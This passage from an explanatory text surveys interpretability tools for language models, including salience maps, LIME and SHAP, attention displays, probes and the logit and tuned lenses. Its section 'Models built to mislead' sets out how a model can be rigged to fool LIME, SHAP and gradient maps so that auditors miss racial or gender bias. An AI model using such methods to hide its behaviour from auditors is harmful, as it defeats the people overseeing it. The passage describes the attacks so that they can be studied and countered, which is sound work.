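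The choice of baseline also changes what an integrated gradients map explains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier gives a review a 0.95 probability of being negative, a row of zero vectors 0.5, and a row of mask tokens 0.8. The word scores must then add up to 0.45 with the zero baseline and 0.15 with the mask baseline. Both calculations are sound, but they compare the review with different baselines. Such a map is therefore hard to interpret unless its maker states the baseline.

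### LIME and SHAP

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME needs no gradients, so it works with any classifier that a user can query. It makes many copies of the text with random words removed and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a weighted sum that predicts the classifier's output from the words that remain. Each word's weight is its score in the map.

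More exactly, LIME looks for the simple model h that minimises

Σ_u π(u) × (f(u) − h(u′))² + Ω(h)

where

- u is an altered copy of the text x, and f(u) is the probability that the classifier gives the label for that copy;
- u′ is a list of ones and zeros that records which words of x remain in u;
- h(u′) = w · u′ is the weighted sum, with one weight in w for each word;
- π(u) = exp(−D(x, u)²/σ²) makes copies close to the original count for more, where D is a distance between texts and σ sets how fast the importance falls with distance;
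- Ω(h) is a penalty that keeps h simple, here by allowing no more than a set number of words to have non-zero weights.

The same formula works for images, with patches of similar pixels in place of words and grey patches in place of missing ones.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of held-out messages. In the salience map for one message, the highest-scoring words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. A count then showed that "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and that 99% of those were in the "Atheism" group. The held-out messages had the same flaw, so measuring accuracy on them did not reveal the problem.

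LIME chooses at random which words to remove, so two runs on the same text can give different maps. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists this sampling as one of several sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations. In experiments by Bastings and colleagues, using 1,000 altered copies of the text gave better results than using 100, but using 3,000 added little.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, asked what the weights ought to be. Their answer, SHAP, uses the Shapley value, which game theorists devised to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members. The score of word i is

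φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

F is the set of all words, S ranges over every subset of F that leaves out word i, |S| is the number of words in S, and f(S) is the model's output given only the words in S. The last bracket is the change in output from adding word i to S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the words in which exactly those in S come before i.

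For the two-word review "not good", a classifier might give these probabilities of "positive": 0.5 with no words, 0.4 with "not" alone, 0.9 with "good" alone and 0.1 with both. Adding "not" changes the output by −0.1 if no words are present and by −0.8 if "good" is already there, so its score is the average, −0.45. Adding "good" changes the output by +0.4 if no words are present and by −0.3 if "not" is already there, so its score is +0.05. The two scores add up to −0.4, the whole drop from 0.5 to 0.1. However, the near-zero score for "good" hides the word's strong effect, whose direction depends on whether "not" is present. Every map that gives each word a single number has this limitation.

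Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values combine three properties: the scores add up to the prediction, features missing from the input get zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. LIME's usual settings don't guarantee all three. Lundberg and Lee also derived a replacement for π(u) that makes LIME's procedure return Shapley values.

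Twenty words have more than a million subsets, so the software works with a sample. It also has to choose what to give the model in place of the missing words. In theory, SHAP averages over everything that could stand there, given the remaining words. To make this practical, programs often assume that features are independent, which is false for the words in a sentence. Choosing a replacement for missing words is therefore as much a problem for LIME and SHAP as for integrated gradients.

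### Randomising the network

A map is faithful if it reflects what the model computes. In their survey, Madsen and colleagues distinguish this standard from whether the map looks sensible to a person.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a minimal test of saliency maps for image classifiers. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and made a new map at each stage. If the map hardly changed, it could not reflect anything the network had learned. In a second test, they trained the network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing about how pictures relate to their true labels, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

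Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps stayed the same no matter how many layers were random, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without a trained model.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. After several blocks of layers were randomised, a viewer could still make out the bird from the original photograph in the maps. But the signs of the scores were scrambled, and the rank correlation between the old and new maps dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The bird stays visible because both methods multiply by the input, which copies the input's structure into the map. In text, the same multiplication would tend to favour words with long embedding vectors, regardless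 of how the later layers use them.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued in response that the outcome depends on the images used. It built images containing two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit, so a good map should highlight a different object for each network. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this version, so the test gave no reason to prefer one to the other.

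The reply weakens the verdict on guided backpropagation more than it weakens the test, which is still used. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a new image classifier and found little similarity between its maps before and after randomising the weights. Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the weights, and a map that changes completely with them could still highlight the wrong pixels every time.

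### Planted shortcuts in text

To check whether a salience map highlights the right words, researchers need to know which words the model used, and nobody knows this for an ordinary model. Bastings and colleagues got around this by altering the training data so that the model would learn to rely on words they had chosen.

Researchers sampled sentences from a collection such as SST-2 and inserted one of two invented tokens into each, labelling the sentence "negative" if it contained one token and "positive" if it contained the other. Adding these examples made the training set 20% larger. On a test set where every example contained a planted token, models trained on the mixture labelled at least 99.7% of examples correctly, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, or chance level. The models trained on the mixture must therefore have relied on the planted tokens, so a faithful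 salience map should rank those tokens highest.

They also planted two harder rules. In the "token in context" rule, the invented token determines the label only if another special token is present. In the "ordered pair" rule, the order of two tokens determines the label. Real models learn similar rules. Earlier studies had found that BERT classifiers trained on IMDB film reviews largely ignored the rest of the text when it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10".

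The table gives the precision of several methods on BERT. Precision is the share of planted tokens that a method ranked at the top. For a rule with two tokens, Bastings and colleagues looked at the top two places. IMDB reviews are about ten times as long as SST-2 sentences.

| Method | SST-2, one token | SST-2, in context | SST-2, ordered pair | IMDB, one token | IMDB, in context | IMDB, ordered pair |
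|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Average of gradient entries | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
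| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

The gradient norm, which other researchers had dismissed because it has no sign, did best. The top two rows use the same gradients and differ only in how they reduce them to one number, so the reduction alone accounts for a drop from 0.99 to 0.41. On IMDB with one planted token, integrated gradients scored 0.59, 0.99 or 0.28 depending on the baseline Bastings and colleagues chose. Raising the number of points along the line from 100 to 1,000 made little difference.

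The methods ranked differently on an LSTM. The gradient norm found the single token in SST-2 with a precision of 0.95 but scored only about 0.5 on both two-token rules. Gradient times input, which did poorly on BERT, scored 1.00 on the single token and 0.76 and 0.92 on the two-token rules. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because it has connections that carry vectors past each layer, but they did not test this.

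The study trained each model only once, and every task was to classify English texts with two possible labels. The planted tokens were new to the vocabulary, and a rule made of ordinary words might be harder to detect. The results therefore support using the gradient norm to look for simple word-based rules in BERT, but it would be rash to extend that to a very different model. Someone with another model could plant the kind of rule they suspect and see which map finds it.

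### Models built to mislead

These tests assume that nobody is trying to deceive the person reading the map. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, considered a company that wants to hide a discriminatory classifier from a regulator. Their attack relies on the fact that LIME and SHAP query the model with altered inputs, which look unlike real data. The company trains a detector to recognise such inputs and deploys the combined model

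e(x) = f(x) if x looks real, and ψ(x) otherwise

where f is the discriminatory classifier and ψ is a harmless one. Real people get decisions from f, while the explanation describes ψ.

One experiment used the records of 6,172 defendants in Florida, a classifier f that based its decision entirely on race, and a harmless classifier ψ that used a made-up feature unrelated to race. LIME ranked the made-up feature first for every held-out defendant. SHAP was harder to mislead. It did not rank race first for 84% of defendants when ψ used one made-up feature, and for 67% when ψ used two. The attack depends on a detector that can distinguish altered records from real ones. When the detector couldn't, both methods correctly ranked race first.

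These data were tables of facts about people. The attack would likely work on text too, since sentences with random words missing are probably just as easy to recognise. *SHLIME* (2025) addresses how to foil the attack and uses the results of Slack and colleagues on the Florida data for reference. More simply, a regulator could compare the model's decisions for real defendants of different races. The combined model has to discriminate in those decisions, since that is its purpose.

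People with access to a model's gradients can also be deceived. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) trained a small "façade" network to give every label nearly the same score while having very large gradients at words of their choice. They then added its output to that of a fine-tuned BERT. The combined model's predictions come almost entirely from BERT, but its gradients come almost entirely from the façade. This is possible because a function can be steep at many points while staying close to one value. They also merged the two networks' layers so that the result had the same size and shape as the larger standard BERT.

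Their gradient map scored each word by the absolute value of gradient times input. When they aimed the façade at the first word of each sentence, the share of SST-2 sentences in which that word had the top score rose from 8.3% to 99.5%. Accuracy barely changed, from 92.7% to 92.8%. They also trained a classifier to tell surgeons from physicians, using biographies they had deliberately skewed by gender. The façade moved the top score to the first word in 97.4% of biographies, which drew attention away from the words that revealed gender.

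Integrated gradients held up much better. On SST-2, the share of sentences in which it ranked the first word highest rose only from 2.2% to 2.8%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to implementation invariance, since the merged model and the original give nearly the same outputs. But when they also trained the original BERT to have small gradients, the figure reached 47.8% on SST-2, although it stayed at 5.6% on a task that compares pairs of sentences.

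Like the regulator in the first case, an auditor could detect the bias by testing the model's behaviour. The façade doesn't change the predictions, so changing "she" to "he" in a biography would still reveal the bias. Both attacks matter most when the developer has a reason to hide something, because they take deliberate work by the developer. Neither study claims that ordinary training produces such models.

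### Reading a map

Suppose integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives "not" the highest score in the gangster line. This means that the method attributes more of the rise in the "negative" score, relative to a row of zero vectors, to "not" than to any other word. It does not mean that deleting "not" would change the prediction, which a reader can test by deleting the word and running the model again.

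The map also does not show whether the model handled the negation or just treated "not" as an unfavourable word. Bastings and colleagues point out that salience reveals neither the model's logic nor the interactions between words.

Blank areas need particular caution, because the model may still rely on the words there. The simple recurrent network tested by Li and colleagues relied on a clause that its map left almost blank, and the attacks were designed to produce blank areas. A surprising highlight is more useful, because it suggests something specific to check. For example, Sundararajan and colleagues found that a question classifier treated the word "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. A researcher can then replace the name in a few dozen questions and count how often the classification changes, or look up how often "Charles" occurs in yes/no questions in the training data.

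### Generated text

Fully explaining a generated answer requires a separate map for each token. Li and colleagues made such maps in 2015 for a network trained to repeat its input. When the network was about to write "hate", the part of the input around "hate" had the most influence. Further into the sentence, the input had less influence and the words already written had more. Just before the network wrote "boring", the words "plot" and "is" in its own output had more influence than "boring" in the input.

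Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a translation from English to German. The map linked "Morgen" mostly to "morning" and "und" mostly to "and". Anyone who knows both languages can check results like these, but there is no similar way to check a map for an essay or a piece of advice.

Length is another difficulty. A 600-token prompt and a 500-token answer have 300,000 scores linking them, not counting the influence of earlier parts of the answer on later ones. Integrated gradients needs 50,000 gradient calculations if it uses 100 points along the line for each answer token. Explaining a single token or a summed score takes less work, but a sum hides the differences between words.

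The growing influence of the model's own words also makes the maps harder to interpret. In the faulty T5 summary, a map for the word "by" might have shown a strong influence from "captain" earlier in the summary and a weak one from the news story. But T5 may have written "captain" because the word was in the story. A map that treats the words already written as fixed input misses this indirect influence, so it would understate the story's contribution. The problem is greater for models that write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, because a map of the final answer may highlight mainly the reasoning just before it and show little influence from the user's question.

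## Displays of attention and hidden states

A transformer computes attention weights and hidden states every time it makes a prediction, so a tool only has to save and draw them. This takes almost no extra computation, whereas salience maps require more after the prediction. Braşoveanu and Andonie (2022) observe in *Visualizing and Explaining Language Models* that most visualisation work on transformers concerned such internal values. But researchers disagreed about what an attention weight explains, and a hidden state is a list of hundreds of numbers that nobody can read directly.

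### How a head computes its weights

Each of a layer's attention heads multiplies every token's hidden state by three trained matrices, which gives the token a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v. The weights that token i gives to tokens 1 to N are

α_i = softmax(q_i · k_1 / √d, …, q_i · k_N / √d)

where d is the number of entries in a query or key. Take the three tokens "was not good" and some invented vectors with d = 4. The query of "good" is (2, 0, 1, 1). The keys are (1, 0, 0, 0) for "was", (2, 1, 1, 1) for "not" and (1, 0, 1, 1) for "good". The dot products are 2, 6 and 4, and dividing them by √4 gives 1, 3 and 2. Softmax turns these into weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. The head's output at "good" is then

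0.09 v_was + 0.67 v_not + 0.24 v_good

An attention heatmap shows these weights as a coloured grid, which for three tokens has three rows and three columns. Each row shows how one token divides its weight among the tokens, so its values add up to 1. Each column shows the weight that one token receives. In GPT-2, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the row for "was", the first token, has to be 1, 0, 0.

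The heatmap shows the attention weights but not the value vectors they multiply. If v_not, the value vector for "not", were close to zero, that token would add almost nothing to the head's output despite its weight of 0.67, and its cell would still have the strongest colour in the row.

An attention heatmap covers only one head in one layer. BERT-base has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 heatmaps for every input, and BERT-large produces 384.

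### BertViz and exBERT

BertViz, described in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019), shows attention at three levels of detail. The model view shows every head as a thumbnail, with a row for each layer. Clicking a thumbnail opens the head view, which lists the tokens twice and connects them with lines that are thicker for larger attention weights. The neuron view shows the query and key entries used to compute each weight.

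Some attention heads have a pattern that is easy to recognise. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019) shows a head in layer 4 of GPT-2 that gives most of its weight to the previous token. Vig found others that link the items of a list or pair up quotation marks. Many lines lead to the first token. Vig thinks this is probably "null attention", which a head places there when nothing in the text is relevant to it, so a thick line to the first token is poor evidence that the token matters.

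In his best-known example, Vig gave GPT-2 the text "The doctor asked the nurse a question", followed by either "She" or "He". The continuations implied that "She" was the nurse and "He" was the doctor. In one head, "She" attended strongly to "nurse", while "He" attended more to "doctor". Vig suggests that the display has located a source of potential bias. The head's pattern fits the bias in the continuations, but he didn't change the head's weights to see whether the continuations changed. BertViz didn't yet support such changes, though he planned to add them.

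The neuron view showed that, in a head whose attention weights fade with distance, the query vectors were nearly the same for every word except the first. The fading could therefore hardly depend on what the words were, and a few neurons seemed to produce most of it.

In *exBERT*, Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann (2019) argue that attention patterns can mislead people who don't know what the hidden states contain. Their tool therefore combines an attention display with a search over hidden states. The user picks a token, and exBERT searches a reference text with grammatical labels for the 50 tokens whose hidden states are most similar, measured by the cosine of the angle between the vectors. Bar charts summarise the labels of the matches.

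*exBERT* hid the word "escape" in "The girl ran to a local pub to escape the din of her city" and searched *The Wizard of Oz* for similar representations at each layer. In layer 1, the matches were mostly punctuation and determiners such as "the". Some verbs appeared in layer 5, and from layer 6 most matches were verbs. BERT's final guesses for the hidden word included "pass", "see" and "hear", all verbs.

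The user can also search by the output of chosen heads. In a search using all the heads in layer 5, the strongest attention fell on a direct object in 18 of the 50 matches, as it did in the original sentence, where the object was "din". No single head showed this pattern, but two heads together did, with some confusion, so a user who viewed the heatmaps one at a time would have missed it.

Like the results of the search behind the faulty T5 summary, these matches need to be compared with a baseline, in this case each category's share of the whole book. Hoover and colleagues note that punctuation and determiners, which filled the results for layer 1, are simply the most common tokens.

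### LSTMVis, and borrowing in both directions

Before transformers became the dominant architecture, Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) built *LSTMVis* for recurrent networks. It plots the value of each entry of the hidden state as a line along the sentence. The user selects some words, such as "a little prince", and sets a threshold, and the tool picks out the entries that stay above it throughout the selection. The user can also require these entries to be below the threshold just before or after the selection. LSTMVis then searches the data for other stretches of text where many of the same entries are high.

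For a network trained to predict the next word of newspaper text, selecting the phrase "a very marked improvement" returned only other noun phrases. Strobelt and colleagues treated this as a clue that needed a separate test, so they recorded which hidden-state entries were high for every noun phrase and verb phrase in a labelled collection and plotted the results. The two types of phrase largely separated, although the network had never received grammatical labels.

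LSTMVis was inspired by visual analysis of image networks, and biologists later began using it. One researcher applied it to a network that predicted where proteins bind to DNA, with base pairs in place of words. He noticed that one layer used very few of its available entries and that another had a badly aligned component.

Attention displays spread from language to vision. Researchers introduced attention to align words in machine translation, and soon used it to show which part of a picture an image-captioning network was drawing on. *AttentionViz* (2023) covers BERT, GPT-2 and ViT, a transformer for images, in one tool. It plots the queries and keys from many inputs together, so a user can see what a head does in general, not just on one sentence.

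### Is attention an explanation?

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether people can treat the words with the highest weights in an attention heatmap as the reasons for a prediction. Their main networks had a single attention layer on top of a bidirectional LSTM. The LSTM produced a hidden state h_t for each word, the attention layer gave each state a weight α_t, and the network made its prediction from the weighted sum Σ_t α_t h_t.

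"Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) rests on two premises. If attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance. Changing the weights should also change the prediction, because otherwise a heatmap of the changed weights would explain the same prediction just as well.

"Attention is not Explanation" compared attention weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one word is removed. It measured agreement using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. On SST film reviews, the average τ between attention and gradients was about 0.4, so the two measures agreed on roughly 70% of pairs. Across all the datasets, this average ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. Replacing the LSTM with a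 simple encoder that processes each word separately raised the range to 0.48 to 0.84.

Gradients can also misrepresent what a network uses, which weakens this premise. Jain and Wallace don't treat them as ground truth, but they point out that gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other much better than either did with attention. Another problem is that τ counts the order of unimportant words as much as that of important ones. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) calls the resulting correlations often misleading. This noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, so it probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

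A likelier cause is that an LSTM's hidden state at one word also contains information about its neighbours, so a high weight on "was" may reflect information about "waste". *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) supports this, finding that attention follows the importance of the hidden states more closely than that of the input words. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* shows that the mismatch can be reduced, using a modified LSTM that raised the correlation between attention and gradients by a relative average of 65%.

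To test the second premise, Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights for each text 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. The change was often tiny, even when one word had originally held most of the weight. They then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one negative review, the emphasis shifted from "waste" to "was", but the output stayed at 0.01, meaning strongly negative. Texts from patients with diabetes were an exception, because a few words indicated the diagnosis and shifting weight away from them did change the prediction.

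### The reply, and what survived

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but disputed Jain and Wallace's second premise, that attention weights don't explain a prediction if different weights would give the same one. A network computes its attention weights with parameters trained jointly with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights directly, separately for each text, so they hadn't shown that any trained network would produce the replacements. IMDb reviews average 179 tokens, and many different weightings of 179 states can give the same single-number output. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that finding a second heatmap consistent with the prediction doesn't make the first one false.

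Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the classifiers needed attention at all by giving every word the same weight. This made almost no difference on two collections of news texts, so they dropped those datasets, which couldn't show whether attention explains a classifier's predictions.

Next they trained eight copies of each model from different random starting points to see how much attention varies without an adversary. Attention was stable on SST but varied widely on hospital records of patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for those records less remarkable.

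They also gave the LSTM's attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its context. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not have helped. The table shows F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision with the share of positive cases found.

| Network and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
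| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network, LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple network, adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The adversary in the last row is a complete LSTM that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to copy the original's predictions while moving its attention away. It minimised

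(difference in predictions) − λ × (difference in attention)

where λ sets how much the second aim counts. This fixes the fault they had found in the earlier experiment, because one set of trained parameters now has to produce the weights for every text.

On IMDb, one such adversary reached an F1 of 0.905, as good as the original, even though its attention differed from the original's by a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.615, out of a maximum of 0.69. On the diabetes records, a similar divergence lowered F1 to 0.690.

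The simple network performed poorly with the adversaries' weights on three of the four datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary attention captures something meaningful about the words. That seems right, but Jain and Wallace asked a different question. The simple network processes each word in isolation, so it benefits from weights that pick out informative words. The adversary could get information about "waste" from the hidden state at "was", so its odd weights may describe its own calculation quite accurately.

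An attention heatmap from such a classifier is not the only faithful account of its prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept this, and *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises their position the same way. The broader claim in Jain and Wallace's title doesn't hold as a general rule. It depends on whether an explanation has to be faithful or only plausible to a reader, and on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train adversaries for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the method failed to produce different attention.

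None of these experiments tested a BERT-style model with 144 heads. The worry about mixed hidden states should apply at least as strongly to such a model, since every layer mixes the tokens again. A BertViz display is best read as a record of how a head distributed its attention weights. To test whether a word mattered, a user still has to edit the word or change the weights.

### Plotting hidden states

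van Aken and Löser (2020) built *VisBERT* to show hidden states instead of attention. It follows the tokens of a question and its source text through BERT's layers, and they report phases that resemble the steps of older language-processing software. To draw vectors of 768 numbers on a screen, such tools have to reduce them to two or three.

The usual method is principal component analysis (PCA). It finds the direction u_1 along which the vectors vary most, then the direction u_2 that varies most among those at right angles to u_1. With m as the average vector, a hidden state h appears at the point

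(u_1 · (h − m), u_2 · (h − m))

A two-dimensional PCA plot of hidden states omits any variation at right angles to its two directions. If a plot keeps the first two of three coordinates, the vectors (0, 0, 3) and (0, 0, −3) appear at the same point, although they are 6 apart. PCA can shrink distances but never stretch them, so a wide gap in the plot means a wide gap between the full vectors, but groups that overlap in the plot may be far apart.

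UMAP, a newer method, first records which vectors are near neighbours and then arranges the points to keep neighbours together. It often shows groups that are not visible with PCA. However, the size of the groups and the distance between them can mean very little, because both depend partly on the settings.

Hidden states pose an additional problem for PCA because a few outlying dimensions can dominate their variation. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found two such dimensions in most layers of Pythia 12B, a text generator, so a PCA plot of those layers would mostly show these two. When the researchers removed them and compared the layers numerically, the layers showed a gradual change with depth. Calculations on the full vectors, such as exBERT's search for neighbours, also avoid the distortions of a two-dimensional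 plot. While designing LSTMVis, Strobelt and colleagues found that overview plots of hidden states revealed few interpretable patterns in large datasets. Their plot of noun and verb phrases was more useful because they already had a specific question to answer.

### Probes

A researcher can train a small classifier, called a probe, to find groups of hidden states instead of looking for them by eye. The probe takes hidden states from a model whose weights stay fixed and predicts a property such as part of speech. The simplest probe computes softmax(Wh + b), where h is the hidden state and training changes only W and b. If the probe labels new words correctly, the hidden states contain information about the property.

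A probe's high accuracy can mislead, because the probe may have learned the property in its own training rather than found it in the model. A probe that can identify the word "dog" from its hidden state can memorise that "dog" is usually a noun, whether or not the model represents nouns as a group. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a control that gives each word in the vocabulary a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. Random labels have no linguistic pattern, so the probe can only memorise them. If it predicts them almost as accurately as real parts of speech, its accuracy is little evidence of what the model represents.

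Even a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Amnesic probing, a method from 2021, tests this by erasing a direction from the hidden states and measuring how far the model's accuracy drops. If the erased direction encoded part of speech and the predictions stayed the same, the model probably wasn't relying on part of speech.

### The logit lens

A text generator already contains a component that turns a hidden state into words. At the end of GPT-2, a matrix W_U converts the last hidden state into a score for each token in the vocabulary. In 2020 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *interpreting GPT*, applied the same step to the hidden states of earlier layers:

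LogitLens(h_ℓ) = LayerNorm[h_ℓ] W_U

Here h_ℓ is the hidden state after layer ℓ, and LayerNorm is the rescaling that GPT-2 applies before W_U. Softmax then gives a probability for every token. No training is necessary. It works, when it does, because each layer adds something to the hidden state rather than replacing it:

h_{ℓ+1} = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ)

The lens leaves out everything that the later layers would have added.

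In GPT-2, the predictions usually moved smoothly towards the final one and were often close to it well before the last layer. After "model with 175", where the correct next word was "billion", middle layers predicted "million" and the final layer predicted a comma. Another text began "Sometimes, when people say plasma, they mean a state of matter" and then repeated "when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" the second time, but the word became the top prediction only in the last layers.

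Readings from the earliest layers were often nonsense, such as "Garland". *interpreting GPT* warns that hidden states probably contain information that can't be expressed as a prediction of the next token, so an early layer may be doing useful computation even when its reading is nonsense. The "plasma" example supports this, since the model must have kept some record of the word to copy it later.

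The method worked less well on other models. Belrose and colleagues found no sensible predictions before layer 21 in GPT-Neo-2.7B. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and a small OPT model, the top prediction was often the word the model had just read. The lens also systematically favoured certain tokens. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average predictions differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits. By comparison, the average predictions of the smallest and largest Pythia models in the study differed from each other by only 0.0068 bits.

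Part of the trouble is that layers can represent the same feature differently, while W_U fits only the last one. Belrose and colleagues therefore trained a translation for each layer:

TunedLens(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

The matrix A_ℓ and the vector b_ℓ are the only trained parts of the tuned lens. They are trained to match the model's final probabilities rather than the correct next word, so training doesn't push the lens to learn facts about language that the model lacks. The tuned lens was less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better across the models tested. When Belrose and colleagues removed the directions with the most influence on the lens from the model's hidden states, the effect on the model's output also tended to be disproportionate. A trained translation can still compute some of what the later layers would, so an early correct answer from the lens doesn't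 prove that the model had already reached it.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) replaces this training with gradients. Its Jacobian lens measures how a small change in a hidden state affects the final layer, at the same token and all later ones, and averages the result over 1,000 prompts. The readout lists words the model is disposed to produce at some point, not only next. When the researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the readouts from its middle layers included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The readouts are noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model, and the basic method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token.

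## Feature visualisation, from image neurons to text neurons

Researchers using a probe or a lens start with a text and interpret the hidden states it produces. In feature visualisation, they start with a neuron and look for the input that activates it most. This often produces a recognisable picture for image classifiers, but for language models it produces vectors that match no word.

### Drawing a picture for one neuron

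Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, applied the method to GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into categories. Let a(x) be the activation of the chosen neuron for an image x. The program starts from random noise, computes the gradient of a with respect to the pixels, and moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises a:

x ← x + η ∇a(x)

Here η is the step size. The network's weights stay fixed and only the image changes. Olah and colleagues ran a refined version of this update for 2,560 steps per image.

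On its own, the procedure doesn't work. It ends in an image full of fine, meaningless patterns to which the neuron nevertheless responds strongly. Part of the cause is the network's design, since layers that skip or pool pixels leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. To get a legible picture, researchers add regularisation, a constraint that favours natural-looking images:

- Blurring the image at each step suppresses the fine patterns, but it also suppresses real edges.
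- Shifting, rotating and rescaling the image slightly before each step removes patterns that only work in one exact position. Olah and colleagues used rotations of up to five degrees.
- Restricting the search to images that a generative model can produce gives the most realistic pictures, but then it is unclear what came from the neuron and what came from the generator.

A single optimised image can also mislead. The image for one GoogLeNet neuron showed eyes and downward curves, as if the neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. Olah and colleagues then generated several images at once, with an extra term in the objective that rewarded differences between them. Some had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron responded to fur instead. Real photographs that activated the neuron broadly confirmed this, and one showed a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

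For another neuron, the varied images showed cats, foxes and car bodies. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. Polysemantic neurons are a problem for every method that tries to give each neuron one description.

### Where the procedure breaks on text

A program can also use gradient ascent to find an input that activates a text neuron, but it has to search over embedding vectors, most of which match no token. To make the result readable, the program has to replace the optimised vector with the nearest token, which may not activate the neuron at all.

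Take an invented model with two tokens, whose embeddings are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a neuron with the activation

a(x) = max(0, x_1 + x_2 − 1.5)

Gradient ascent might reach the vector (3, 2), where the activation is 3.5. The nearest token, (1, 0), gives an activation of 0, and so does the other token. The search has therefore found a strong activation that no token in the vocabulary can produce.

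Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, found an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 between an optimised vector and the closest real embedding, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. When they rounded the optimised vectors to the closest real embeddings, the resulting phrases activated the neurons less than phrases found by searching existing text.

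They therefore optimised a mixture of words instead of a free vector. At each position, the program holds a probability p_v for every word v in the vocabulary and feeds the network the average of all the embeddings, weighted by p. This keeps the input between real words, but a blend of "cat" and "under" is still not a word. To push the mixture towards a single word, Poerner and colleagues used the Gumbel-softmax trick:

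p′ = softmax[(log p + g) / τ]

The vector g is random noise, and τ is a temperature that the program lowers during the search. Without the noise, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 stay the same at τ = 1, but at τ = 0.1 the first word's probability rises to 0.999. The search can therefore move smoothly between words early on, and by the end it has effectively chosen one.

Their test model was a small recurrent network trained on 566,435 image captions. One half predicted the next word, and the other half predicted visual features of the scene. The table compares the caption phrase that most activated a neuron with the phrase the optimisation produced. Activations are in brackets, and the spelling errors come from the model's dictionary.

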